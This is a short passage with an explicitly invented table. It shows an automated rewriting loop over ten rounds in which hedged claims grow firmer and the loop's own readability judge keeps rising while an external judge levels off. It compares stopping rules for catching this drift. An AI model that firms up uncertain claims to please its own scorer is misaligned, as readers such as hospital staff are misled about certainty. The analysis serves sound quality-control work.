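
The invented figures below show what the measurements might look like if the loop ran for all ten rounds without restoring any sentences. Both judges rate readability from 1 to 10.

| Round | Change since last round | Change in word count | Distance from original | Uncertain claims now firmer | Loop's judge | External judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | −6% | 14% | 0 of 8 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
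| 2 | 6% | −4% | 18% | 0 of 8 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| 3 | 3% | −1% | 20% | 1 of 8 | 7.6 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 1.5% | −1% | 21% | 2 of 8 | 7.9 | 7.1 |
| 5 | 0.9% | 0% | 21% | 3 of 8 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 0.6% | 0% | 23% | 5 of 8 | 8.6 | 6.9 |

The edit-distance rule alone would stop the loop after round 5, when three uncertain claims had become firmer. The loop's own judge would select the version from round 10, by which point there were five such claims. The check on individual claims gives the earliest warning, in round 3. The external score has nearly stopped rising by then, so the hospital would keep the version from round 2.
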